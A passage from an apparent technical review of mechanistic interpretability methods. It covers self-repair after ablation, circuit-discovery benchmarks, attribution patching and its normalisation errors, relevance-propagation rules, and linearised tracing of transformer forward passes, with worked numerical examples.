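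McGrath and colleagues found that later layers compensate when a whole layer's output is replaced in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, and they named this the Hydra effect. For each prompt, they replaced a layer's output with its values from 15 other prompts. They measured compensation by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later attention and MLP layers. At attention layer 23 of 32, the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation. Compensation was incomplete on average at every layer past the thirteenth.

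Rushing and Nanda used resample ablation to study individual heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-7B models on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

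Some of this repair comes from normalisation alone. When removing a head lowers the final scale, all the remaining contributions grow, as in the three-write example. Even a small fall can matter. If two tokens' logits differ by 10, a 2% fall in the scale widens the gap by about 0.2, compared with about 1 for a large direct effect from one head.

Pythia's parallel blocks make it possible to isolate the effect of the normalisation scale, because no other component comes after the last-layer heads. Removing some of these heads still lowered the logit by less than their direct effects, and only a change in the scale could have caused the difference.

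For heads in other layers, Rushing and Nanda subtracted the responses of later heads and MLPs from the total repair and attributed the remainder to the final scale. Across many layers and models, this remainder averaged around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect. The figure is rough because they measured only the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects, and capped each token's share between 0% and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating the average. The paper sometimes describes it as 30% of self-repair, which is a different quantity. If the direct effect is 1, and the scale restores 0.3 while other components restore another 0.3, the scale accounts for 30% of the direct effect but half of the self-repair.

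MLP neurons that normally erase part of a head's output also help compensate for the head's removal, because they then erase less. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most on each token made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. In Pythia-160M, the neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt.

Such opposition also exists when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers partly reverse the output of the layer just before them in five of seven model families. Doubling a layer's output made the next layer oppose it more. Removing the output often made the next layer write in the missing direction instead, especially early in the network. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern between neighbouring layers, so the pattern probably doesn't explain the backup heads in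 the IOI circuit.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the apparent repair in that circuit comes from heads that already oppose one another in the intact model, and that zero and mean ablation disturb this balance by different amounts. On this account, much of what looks like one head taking over from another is existing opposition becoming weaker.

### What self-repair means for attribution

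The effect of removing a component can therefore understate what the component contributed to the original prediction. The small change in output is measured correctly, but a search that keeps only components with large removal effects may miss both an important head and the backups that make up for its loss.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) demonstrates the problem with backup heads in the IOI circuit. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone placed a random backup above a random other head 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Ranking them by how much each head's effect grew after the name movers were removed did so 94% of the time. It is hard to know which heads to remove first, because there are far too many combinations to try them all.

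Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the LayerNorm scale, using path patching, or avoiding zero ablation. Freezing the scale stops normalisation from compensating for the ablation, but later heads and neurons can still do so. Holding those fixed as well leaves only the component's direct effect, which excludes its useful effects through later layers.

They also argue that self-repair is a less serious problem for finding circuits than for measuring exact effects. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out even if repair hides part of their effect. Borderline components are more likely to fall on the wrong side of the cut-off. McGrath and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether credit belongs to the layer that produced the answer or to the layers that would have compensated without it.

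### How well patching finds circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues built, compares methods for finding circuits on four tasks. Each method scores the model's edges, and the benchmark keeps the highest-scoring ones and patches the rest with activations from a counterfactual prompt. It then calculates faithfulness:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

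Here $m$ is the logit difference between the two prompts' answers, $C$ is the circuit, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything patched. The main score for how well a circuit matches the model is the average distance of $f$ from 1 over a range of circuit sizes, so lower is better. A separate test uses a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit and measures how well each method ranks the true edges above the others.

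| Method | IOI, GPT-2 Small (distance) | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (distance) | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (distance) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| A gradient estimate (EAP-IG-activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

Exact patching does very well on GPT-2 Small but poorly on Qwen, and on the known circuit it scores below random edges. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the poor results arise because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it tests each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when many change at once. Self-repair can make such predictions fail. Exact patching needed too much compute to run on the benchmark's larger models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

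The choice of replacement activations matters here too. With the same gradient method on GPT-2 Small, the distance was 0.03 for circuits found with counterfactual activations and 0.29 for those found with average activations. Counterfactual activations do better partly because the benchmark also uses them to test the circuits.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on the same benchmark. Among other improvements, one team discarded edges whose estimated effects changed sign between samples of the data. Its IOI circuits reached distances of 0.02 for GPT-2 Small and 0.01 for Qwen. Another team scored whole paths from input to output. Its distances were 0.02 for GPT-2 Small but 0.57 for Qwen, a gap similar to that of exact edge patching.

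A good faithfulness score doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size and found that the one with the higher faithfulness score sometimes behaved worse on held-out data. Changing the intervention used in the test also changed which circuit looked better. For similar reasons, *CircuitKIT* (2026) evaluates circuits on six criteria, including whether the same circuit emerges from different samples of data and whether its score holds up under paraphrasing.

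Circuits may also fail on slightly different prompts. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a GPT-2 circuit found on IOI sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on similar sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people. The circuit kept only 5% of the edges, chosen using a gradient estimate, so the low scores may partly reflect that approximation. Still, a patching result is best treated as evidence only about the prompts and replacements tested, until others give similar results.

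MIB measures only whether a method finds the right parts of a model. The next step, explaining what those parts do, still depends largely on human analysis. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) proposes a benchmark for this step.

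## Gradient estimates of patching and how they handle normalisation

Activation patching is too slow for a complete search of a large model. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, uses gradients to estimate the effect of every patch at once. The estimates are good for some activations and poor for others, and published results conflict on how much of the error comes from normalisation.

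### The first-order estimate

Let $z$ be an activation's value on the prompt we patch into and $z'$ its value on the other prompt. Let $f$ be the metric, such as the logit difference between two names, as a function of that one activation. Attribution patching keeps only the first term of the Taylor series for the patch's effect:

$$f(z') - f(z) \approx (z' - z) \cdot \nabla f(z)$$

A forward pass on each prompt gives $z$ and $z'$ for every component. One backward pass from the metric, on the prompt we patch into, then gives all the gradients. Each estimate then takes only a subtraction and a dot product. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four forward passes, however many activations we test.

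The estimates for the heads in one layer add up exactly to the estimate for the layer, because the heads all write to the same stream and share its gradient. Estimates from different layers don't add up this way, since a later head's output may differ between the prompts only because an earlier head's output does.

Nanda compared the estimates with real patching in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. They agreed well for head outputs, queries, keys, values, attention patterns and most layer outputs, but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. That layer seems to act as an extension of the embedding in this model. Tokens are discrete, so the slope at one token's embedding may be a poor predictor of what happens at another's.

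Nanda recommends using the estimates to choose candidates and then checking the top ones with real patching. An overestimate leads only to an unnecessary check, but an important component may never be checked if its effect is underestimated.

### Why the scores can sum to zero

In the earlier example, the writes $a = (3, 0)$, $b = (1, 2)$ and $c = (0, 2)$ produce the stream (4, 4), the scale is 4, the unembedding vector is (1, 0) and the logit is 1. Using the Jacobian of RMSNorm, the gradient of the logit with respect to the stream is

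$$g = \frac{1}{r}\left(u - \frac{u \cdot x}{\lVert x \rVert^2}\,x\right) = \frac{1}{4}\Big[(1, 0) - (0.5, 0.5)\Big] = (0.125, -0.125)$$

The dot product of $g$ with each write estimates the effect of having that write instead of zero:

| Write | Full gradient | Frozen scale | True effect of the write |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a = (3, 0)$ | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.657 |
| $b = (1, 2)$ | −0.125 | 0.25 | −0.177 |
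| $c = (0, 2)$ | −0.25 | 0 | −0.265 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 0.215 |

The gradient scores sum to zero, although the logit being attributed is 1. This holds for any stream $x$ and any unembedding vector. Multiplying the stream by a positive number $t$ multiplies the scale by the same number, so the logit $f$ satisfies $f(tx) = f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ at $t = 1$ gives $x \cdot \nabla f(x) = 0$. Since $x$ is the sum of the writes, their scores sum to $x \cdot \nabla f(x)$, which is zero.

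Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derived the same result for LayerNorm, including the small constant $\epsilon$ under the square root. Let $R(x_i) = x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ be the score of entry $i$ before normalisation and $R(y_i)$ its score afterwards. Then

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

If $\epsilon$ were zero, none of the total would remain. With a variance of 16 and a typical $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, less than a millionth remains. Ali and colleagues call this "relevance collapse".

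The cancellation applies to routes that pass through the normalisation. Every route passes through the final normalisation, but earlier in a pre-normalised model the stream also bypasses each normalisation. Lengthening the stream there therefore affects the output, and the scores for the whole model need not sum to zero.

The individual scores can be useful even though they total zero. In the table, the full gradient gets all three signs right, while the frozen scale gives $b$ the wrong sign and $c$ a score of zero. The gradient is correct for small changes, but errors arise when it is used for large ones. The next table replaces the stream (4, 4) with other values and compares the true change in the logit with both estimates.

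| New stream | True change | Full gradient | Frozen scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2), after deleting $c$ | +0.265 | +0.25 | 0 |
| (8, 8), same direction but twice as long | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| (−4, 4), same length but at a right angle | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| (4, −4), same length but at a right angle | 0 | +1 | 0 |

If the new stream has the same norm as the old one, freezing the scale is exact because the scale doesn't change. The full gradient gives the wrong answer because $g \cdot x = 0$, so its estimate $g \cdot (x' - x)$ reduces to $g \cdot x'$, which leaves out the old stream's contribution.

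This matters because patching the whole stream usually swaps one long vector for another of similar length. Nanda had expected the estimate to be nearly perfect for the stream close to the last layer, where little computation remains, but found that LayerNorm ruined it there too. Nanda suggests treating the scale as a constant during the backward pass, provided the model doesn't use normalisation for any important computation. Entropy neurons, which work by changing the scale, are a known exception.

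Kramár and colleagues analysed when this remedy helps, using a toy model that only divides a vector by its length. Take the original vector as (1, 0) and the replacement as $(p, q)$, with length $\rho = \sqrt{p^2 + q^2}$. The distances between each estimate and the true output are

$$\text{error}_{\text{full}} = \sqrt{2 + q^2 - \frac{2(p + q^2)}{\rho}}, \qquad \text{error}_{\text{frozen}} = |\rho - 1|$$

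Freezing gives the better estimate when the original and replacement vectors have the same length. It also does so when they are more than 60 degrees apart, except in some cases where the replacement is very long. When the replacement is close to the original, freezing mostly makes the estimate worse. Kramár and colleagues therefore expect it to help with whole streams but to be of little use for single heads and neurons, though they left testing this to others.

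### Smaller patches and averaged gradients

Patching component outputs instead of the whole residual stream is one way to avoid the problem. In hundreds of dimensions, a single head's output is usually almost orthogonal to the rest of the stream and much shorter, so the patch hardly changes the normalisation scale.

In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) measured the Pearson correlation between attribution patching and real patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. In GPT-2 Small, the correlation was 0.98 for attention outputs, 0.75 for the residual stream and only 0.20 for MLP outputs. In GPT-2 Large, it fell to 0.46 for attention outputs and 0.01 for MLP outputs. Patching smaller pieces therefore doesn't reliably fix the approximation. An early layer's output can make up a large share of the residual stream at that point, and the gradient also passes through nonlinear steps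 other than normalisation.

Integrated gradients, an older attribution method, deals with large changes by averaging the gradient along a straight line between the two values. Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, give the standard formula. For entry $d$ of an input that moves from a baseline $x^0$ to $x$,

$$\text{IG}_d = (x_d - x^0_d)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x^0 + t(x - x^0)\big)}{\partial x_d}\,dt$$

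The entries' scores add up to $f(x) - f(x^0)$, a property called completeness. In the example, moving the stream from (4, 4) to (−4, 4) changes the logit by −2, but the gradient at the starting point predicts −1. Averaging the gradients a quarter and three quarters of the way along the line gives an estimate of −2.02.

The baseline still matters. On a line from the zero vector to (4, 4), the direction never changes, so the logit is about 1 and the gradient along the line is about zero almost everywhere. The logit rises from 0 to 1 within the first few thousandths of the path, where $\epsilon$ is not negligible. Ten evenly spaced samples would miss this rise and again give a total of about zero. A baseline from a real prompt avoids this because its stream normally points in a different direction.

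Suzuki and colleagues found a related sensitivity in BERT-base. They applied integrated gradients to attention and to the MLP separately, then checked whether the combined scores matched those for the whole layer. The attention baseline affected the match by far the most, and the best baseline was the embedding of the token whose new vector they were explaining.

EAP-IG applies the same averaging to edges between components. For an edge from sender $s$ to receiver $v$, with $m$ steps, the score is

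$$\text{score}(s \to v) = (z'_s - z_s) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v f\Big(z + \tfrac{k}{m}(z' - z)\Big)$$

where $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the receiver's input. One version takes the steps between the prompts' input embeddings and another between their internal activations. The second version is the gradient estimate that did far better than exact edge patching on Qwen-2.5 in the MIB benchmark. That benchmark scores whole circuits, so it doesn't tell us how closely each edge's score matches its own patching effect. The averaging also multiplies the number of backward passes by $m$.

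### AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that matter but receive low scores from attribution patching. They found two common causes, neither of which involves normalisation, and corrected both in a method called AtP\*.

One cause is saturated attention. If a head gives a token 99.9% of its attention, a small change in the query barely affects this weight, so the gradient is close to zero. Suppose a patch lowers that token's attention score by 10 relative to the others. The weight really falls by 0.956, to about 4%, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.01. AtP\* therefore recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them:

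$$\text{score}(\text{query}) = (A' - A) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial A}$$

Here $A$ holds the head's original attention weights and $A'$ holds the weights with the patched query. Keys get a similar correction. Correcting every query and key in the model takes less compute than two more forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 1 and an effect through later layers of −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the total comes out as 0.01, a tenth of its true size. AtP\* reduces this risk with a step called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each of the $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer:

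$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\text{score}_{\ell}(n)\big|$$

Blocking a layer removes the routes through it, so effects that cancel in the full gradient may no longer cancel. The divisor is $L - 1$ because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero.

In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about which country Barcelona is in, GradDrop greatly improved the rank of three neurons that plain attribution patching had missed. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, which suggests strong cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

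Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes needed to find the most important components and confirm them by patching, but didn't report correlations with real patching. Plain attribution patching beat every gradient-free method they tried, and AtP\* improved on it.

GradDrop, the correction for cancellation, helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because cancellation depends heavily on the prompt. For that case, Kramár and colleagues recommend only the query and key correction for attention, and plain attribution patching for neurons. To check for effects that the estimates missed, they also patch random groups of the low-ranked components, which puts an upper limit on the effect that any of them could have.

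### Rules that stop the gradient at the scale

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the model's output score backwards, dividing it at each layer among that layer's inputs. Its central requirement is conservation, meaning that the total stays the same from layer to layer. The zero-sum result shows that an ordinary gradient through a normalisation conserves none of the total, because the attributions it produces sum to zero.

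Ali and colleagues restore conservation by treating the scale as a constant. They do the same with attention weights, for which ordinary gradients also fail to conserve the total. In software, one command at each place stops gradients from flowing through the computation of that value. Multiplying each input by its modified gradient then gives the relevance scores.

In the three-write example, the modified gradient is $u/r = (0.25, 0)$, so each write gets the same score as in direct logit attribution. Relevance propagation can be seen as extending the frozen-scale calculation backwards through earlier layers.

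Rezaei Jafari and colleagues combined these rules with attribution patching in a method called relevance patching, or RelP. It replaces the gradient with the modified one, $\rho$, and keeps everything else:

$$\text{score} = (z' - z) \cdot \rho$$

The next table lists the rules, with square brackets around whatever the backward pass treats as constant. Linear layers keep their ordinary gradient.

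| Rule | Applies to | Formula | Models in the IOI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-rule | LayerNorm, RMSNorm | $y = (x - \mu)/[\sigma]$ | All |
| Identity rule | GELU, SiLU | $y = x \odot [\Phi(x)]$ | All |
| Half-rule | Gated MLPs | $y = \tfrac{1}{2}\,x \odot g(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[x \odot g(x)]$ | Qwen2, Gemma 2 |
| AH-rule | Attention | $y_j = \sum_i [A_{ij}]\,x_i$ | None |

For GELU, $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The identity rule can make a large difference when a neuron switches on. If the neuron's input rises from −1 to 1, GELU's output rises by 1. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 0.17 because the slope at −1 is slightly negative. The identity rule predicts a rise of 0.32, which is too small but has the right sign.

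The half-rule applies to products of two quantities that both depend on the input, because multiplying the input by its gradient would count such a product twice. The AH-rule assigns no credit to queries and keys. That would be a serious omission in the IOI circuit, where the S-inhibition heads work through the name movers' queries, but RelP's IOI test didn't use the AH-rule.

The correlations with real patching were as follows, with attribution patching before the arrow and RelP after it:

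| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
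| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, using the same number of passes (two forward and one backward). The gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Patching effects in Qwen2-7B, the largest model, remained hard to estimate with either method.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also compared RelP with integrated gradients on subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They used each method to find circuits of features from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations in more interpretable units. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful on new sentences, although integrated gradients took ten steps for each estimate.

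AttnLRP, a 2024 method, belongs to the same family. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a closely related version, in which the relevance of an input $x$ to a prediction $v$ is

$$R(x) = x \odot \widetilde{\nabla}_x v$$

The tilde marks a gradient with altered backward rules at activation functions, attention and normalisation. AttnLRP and the work by Ali and colleagues dealt mainly with relevance for input features, so neither provides correlations for internal components like those in the table. Ali and colleagues tested their explanations by adding and removing parts of the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that early implementations applied relevance rules only inside attention blocks and left out the MLPs' activation functions.

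### Conflicting evidence about the role of normalisation

Baroni and colleagues tested whether LayerNorm is the main source of error in attribution patching. They compared two copies of GPT-2 Small, one fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm and one that kept it but had the same amount of fine-tuning. On 480 IOI prompts, they patched the residual stream before every block and summed the absolute differences between attribution patching and real patching across token positions.

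These errors did not shrink without LayerNorm, although they should have if it were the main problem. The average improvement per layer was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, so the model without LayerNorm did slightly worse if anything. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinear steps. Yet on the same task in the original GPT-2 Small, RelP raised the correlation for the residual stream from 0.75 to 0.97 with a set of rules that includes a frozen scale.

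The choice of site can't explain this, because both results concern the residual stream. The prompts are also similar, since both experiments swap the names in IOI sentences. Baroni and colleagues patched clean activations into the corrupted run, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues patched in the other direction. Kramár and colleagues found that AtP\* performed notably worse in the clean-to-corrupted direction on IOI in Pythia-12B and couldn't explain why, but their corrupted prompts used a third name. Direction should matter much less when two prompts only exchange the same two names, because either prompt can serve as the clean one.

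The identity rule is a better candidate for the source of the gain. In GPT-2, RelP differs from attribution patching only in treating LayerNorm's scale and the factor inside GELU as constants. Attention can't explain the gain, because both methods use its ordinary gradient. If most of the gain comes from GELU, the two results are compatible, and Baroni and colleagues are right to look beyond LayerNorm. The large improvement for MLP outputs would fit this explanation. Nanda's result near the last layer fits it less well, because few GELUs remain there to cause errors.

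The experiments also differ in that RelP changes only the estimate, while Baroni and colleagues changed the model and therefore the true patching effects as well. Without normalisation, a longer replacement stream reaches the later heads and neurons at its full length, which could push them further from the point where the gradient was measured. Removing one source of error might then make others worse. This effect may be small, because the fine-tuning penalised differences in length between token positions.

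Finally, the two groups used different metrics. If every estimate were half the true effect, the correlation would be 1, but the absolute error would be 50%. RelP could therefore improve the pattern of scores across layers and positions without making their sizes much more accurate. Neither group reported the other's metric for this comparison. Averaging over layers may also hide a benefit in late layers if early ones got worse.

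Neither group measured the accuracy of the LN-rule on its own. Ali and colleagues tried it without the AH-rule, but only to explain inputs. Separating its effect from the identity rule's would require running attribution patching on GPT-2 Small with the LN-rule alone, the identity rule alone and both together, using the same prompts and both metrics. Repeating this on the copy without LayerNorm would be especially informative, because the LN-rule changes nothing in that model and any gain from RelP would have to come from the identity rule.

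## Linearising a single forward pass

Relevance rules freeze some of a model's nonlinear factors to get better gradients. Several methods freeze all of them, holding normalisation scales, attention weights and the MLPs' activations or gates at the values they had on one prompt. This makes the model a linear map from the token embeddings to the logits. An analyst can then follow contributions along every route through the model, including routes through later components, but the map is valid only for that prompt.

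### Why the frozen model gives the same output

Most nonlinear steps in a transformer multiply a linear term by a factor that depends on the input. In normalisation this factor is the scale, and in attention it is the attention weights. Llama's gated MLPs have two such steps. Their activation function, SiLU, multiplies its input $x$ by $\text{sigmoid}(x)$, and the MLP multiplies the "up" projection by the SiLU of the "gate" projection, where both are linear projections of the stream.

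Write such a step as $f(x) = c(x)\,x$. If we record $c$ at the observed input $x^*$ and treat it as a constant, the step becomes the linear map $c(x^*)\,x$, which equals $f(x^*)$ when $x = x^*$. The same is true of a whole stack of these steps. In a model without bias vectors, the output $y^*$ is therefore a matrix times each input embedding, added up over the tokens:

$$y^* = \sum_i J^+_i\, x^*_i$$

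In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) computed these matrices for Llama 3, Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and other open models. The software "detaches" each data-dependent factor, treating it as a constant, and then takes the Jacobian. For Llama 3.2 3B, this detached Jacobian has one 3,072 by 3,072 matrix per input token, and each matrix depends on the whole prompt. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce the model's final vector, but the detached Jacobian did, with a relative error of about one in a million at 32-bit precision and one in a thousand at 16-bit.

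Golden then split each matrix into pairs of input and output directions, ordered by strength. A few pairs were much stronger than the rest. The strongest output directions corresponded to words such as "most", the model's prediction, and the input directions to words from the prompt such as "bridge" and "Marin".

### What exact reproduction leaves open

The frozen map matches the output at one point, but it can have the wrong slope there. At an input of 2, SiLU gives 1.762, and the frozen map, which multiplies the input by 0.881, gives the same value. If the input rises to 2.1, the true output rises by 0.109. The ordinary gradient also predicts 0.109, but the frozen map predicts 0.088. The frozen map can be far off for a large change. At an input of −2 it gives −1.762, while the true value is −0.238. Golden notes that the match fails even very close to the prompt.

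Exactness is also a weak requirement. A 3,072 by 3,072 matrix has over nine million entries, and matching one output vector gives only 3,072 equations. Many different matrices therefore reproduce the output exactly, and they can lead to different attributions.

A gated neuron outputs SiLU(gate) × up. If component A adds 2 to the gate only and component B adds 3 to the up-projection only, the output is SiLU(2) × 3 = 1.762 × 3 = 5.28.

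| Calculation | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the gate | 0 | 5.28 | 5.28 |
| Freeze the up-projection and the sigmoid | 5.28 | 0 | 5.28 |
| Average of the two | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |
| Actual effect of removing the component | 5.28 | 5.28 | 10.57 |

The first three rows all reproduce the output exactly. The detached Jacobian corresponds to the first row, so it gives a component no credit for opening the gate, just as freezing the attention weights gives no credit to queries and keys. A tiny reconstruction error therefore confirms that the software froze the right factors, but it is not evidence that the credit is assigned correctly.

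### Tracing the important routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, freeze the normalisation scales and attention weights of a forward pass to draw a graph of the routes behind a prediction. They split each attention layer's output into one vector per head and attended position, but keep each MLP layer's output whole. The algorithm starts from the final residual stream at the last token, keeps every incoming vector whose importance exceeds a threshold, moves to the streams those vectors came from, and repeats.

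The importance of a vector $z_j$ in a sum $y$ depends on how close it is to the sum:

$$\text{proximity}(z_j, y) = \max\big(\lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert z_j - y \rVert_1,\; 0\big), \qquad \text{importance}(z_j, y) = \frac{\text{proximity}(z_j, y)}{\sum_k \text{proximity}(z_k, y)}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. For the writes (3, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 2), which sum to (4, 4), the proximities are 3, 3 and 2, so the importances are 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%. The last write gets a quarter of the credit although its direct score for the chosen token was zero. The formula doesn't involve a target token at all. It also can't give a negative value, so it doesn't separate a head that promotes the answer from one that suppresses it.

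On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, the routes contained most of the heads that Wang and colleagues found by path patching, plus several that were active on nearly every prompt. Ferrando and Voita removed these extra heads by subtracting the results for prompts with three different names. The whole analysis took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, the patching-based circuit search.

They also used the method to show how much the results of patching depend on the contrasting prompt. In a task where the model must complete "from the year XXYY to the year XX" with a later year, earlier researchers had used 01 as the contrasting value of YY. The routes for 01 were nearly the same as those for the original prompts, presumably because the model still has to avoid 00. With 00 as the contrast, the task-specific heads became less important.

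The method needs no contrasting prompt, so it also works on ordinary text. On 1,000 web sentences, heads that attend to the previous token were among the most important in Llama 2 7B. But *The Same But Different (2024)*, which used the method alongside path patching to study multilingual models, reports that the method tends to find more generic components and larger circuits.

### Carrying the parts forwards

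*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the residual stream into parts at the start and carries every part through the model. The analyst chooses the parts, for example one per input token, attention head or neuron. Each normalisation divides every part by the scale of the whole stream, and each head moves the parts using the observed attention weights.

The MLP needs a further rule, because a neuron has a single activation that all the parts produced together. DePass keeps the activation fixed and gives part $m$ this share of the neuron's output:

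$$\alpha_m = \frac{e^{a_m}}{\sum_{m'} e^{a_{m'}}}, \qquad a_m = w^{\text{in}} \cdot x_m$$

The shares are positive and add up to one, so the parts sum to the original stream. But a part that contributes nothing to the neuron's input still gets a share, because $e^0 = 1$. If one part contributes 2 and 100 others contribute 0, the part that activated the neuron gets 6.9% of the neuron's output and the others share the rest. The result therefore depends on how finely the analyst divides the stream.

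Hong and colleagues tested DePass by masking input tokens in Llama-2-13B-chat. Masking the tokens DePass ranked highest lowered the probability of the right answer more than masking those chosen by gradient and attention methods. When they kept only the top tokens, the methods performed about equally, with attention slightly ahead.

In another experiment, models answered questions after reading false information. The researchers trained a probe to detect untruthful internal states, used DePass to divide the probe's reading among the input tokens, and masked the tokens most responsible. When Llama-3.1-8B completed factual statements, the false information cut its accuracy from 60.6% to 3.3%, and masking restored it to 59.2%. An earlier method, which masks tokens whose own internal states look untruthful, reached only 16.0%. On multiple-choice questions with Qwen2-7B, however, the earlier method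 did better, reaching 68.4% compared with 64.9% for DePass.

### Carrying the target backwards

Carrying thousands of parts forwards is slow. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) instead carries one vector per position backwards, starting with the unembedding vector of the chosen token. At each earlier point, the vector is the direction in which a write would raise that token's logit through all later routes in the frozen model. A component's score is the dot product of its output with this vector, so one backward pass scores every component.

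Let $t_{\text{out}}$ be the vector after a layer. The recursion for a serial layer goes through the MLP first and then through attention:

$$t_{\text{mid}} = t_{\text{out}} + \sum_n g_n(t_{\text{out}}), \qquad t_{\text{in}} = t_{\text{mid}} + \sum_h g_h(t_{\text{mid}})$$

For neuron $n$, let $s$ be the input to its gate, $\alpha = \text{SiLU}(s)$ the gate's value and $z$ the value of its up-projection. Let $\lambda = w^{\text{out}} \cdot t_{\text{out}}$ measure how much the neuron's output vector helps the target. Then

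$$g_n = \mu_{\text{up}}\,\alpha\lambda\,\tilde w_{\text{up}} + \mu_{\text{gate}}\,\frac{\alpha}{s}\,z\lambda\,\tilde w_{\text{gate}}, \qquad \tilde w = \frac{\gamma \odot w}{r}$$

Each weight vector $\tilde w$ that reads from the stream includes the gain and is divided by $r$, the frozen scale observed at that layer and position.

The weights $\mu_{\text{up}}$ and $\mu_{\text{gate}}$ add up to one, so the method, like RelP's half-rule, doesn't count the product twice. Jantsch and colleagues set each weight to one half, as in the third row of the gated-neuron table.

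An attention head has three routes:

$$g_h = \mu_V\,g_V + \mu_Q\,g_Q + \mu_K\,g_K, \qquad \mu_V = \tfrac12,\quad \mu_Q = \mu_K = \tfrac14$$

The value route sends the target back through the output and value matrices to each attended position, multiplied by the attention weight. The query and key routes need to know how the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ affects the target:

$$\delta_{ij} = A_{ij}\,(v_j - \bar v_i)\cdot W_O^{\top} t_{\text{mid}}$$

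Here $v_j$ is the value vector at position $j$ and $\bar v_i$ is the head's weighted average. Attending more to $j$ helps if $v_j$ supports the target more than $\bar v_i$ does. The query route multiplies $\delta_{ij}$ by the key and sends the result to position $i$. The key route multiplies $\delta_{ij}$ by the query and sends the result to position $j$. Both routes pass through weights that include the gain and the frozen scale.

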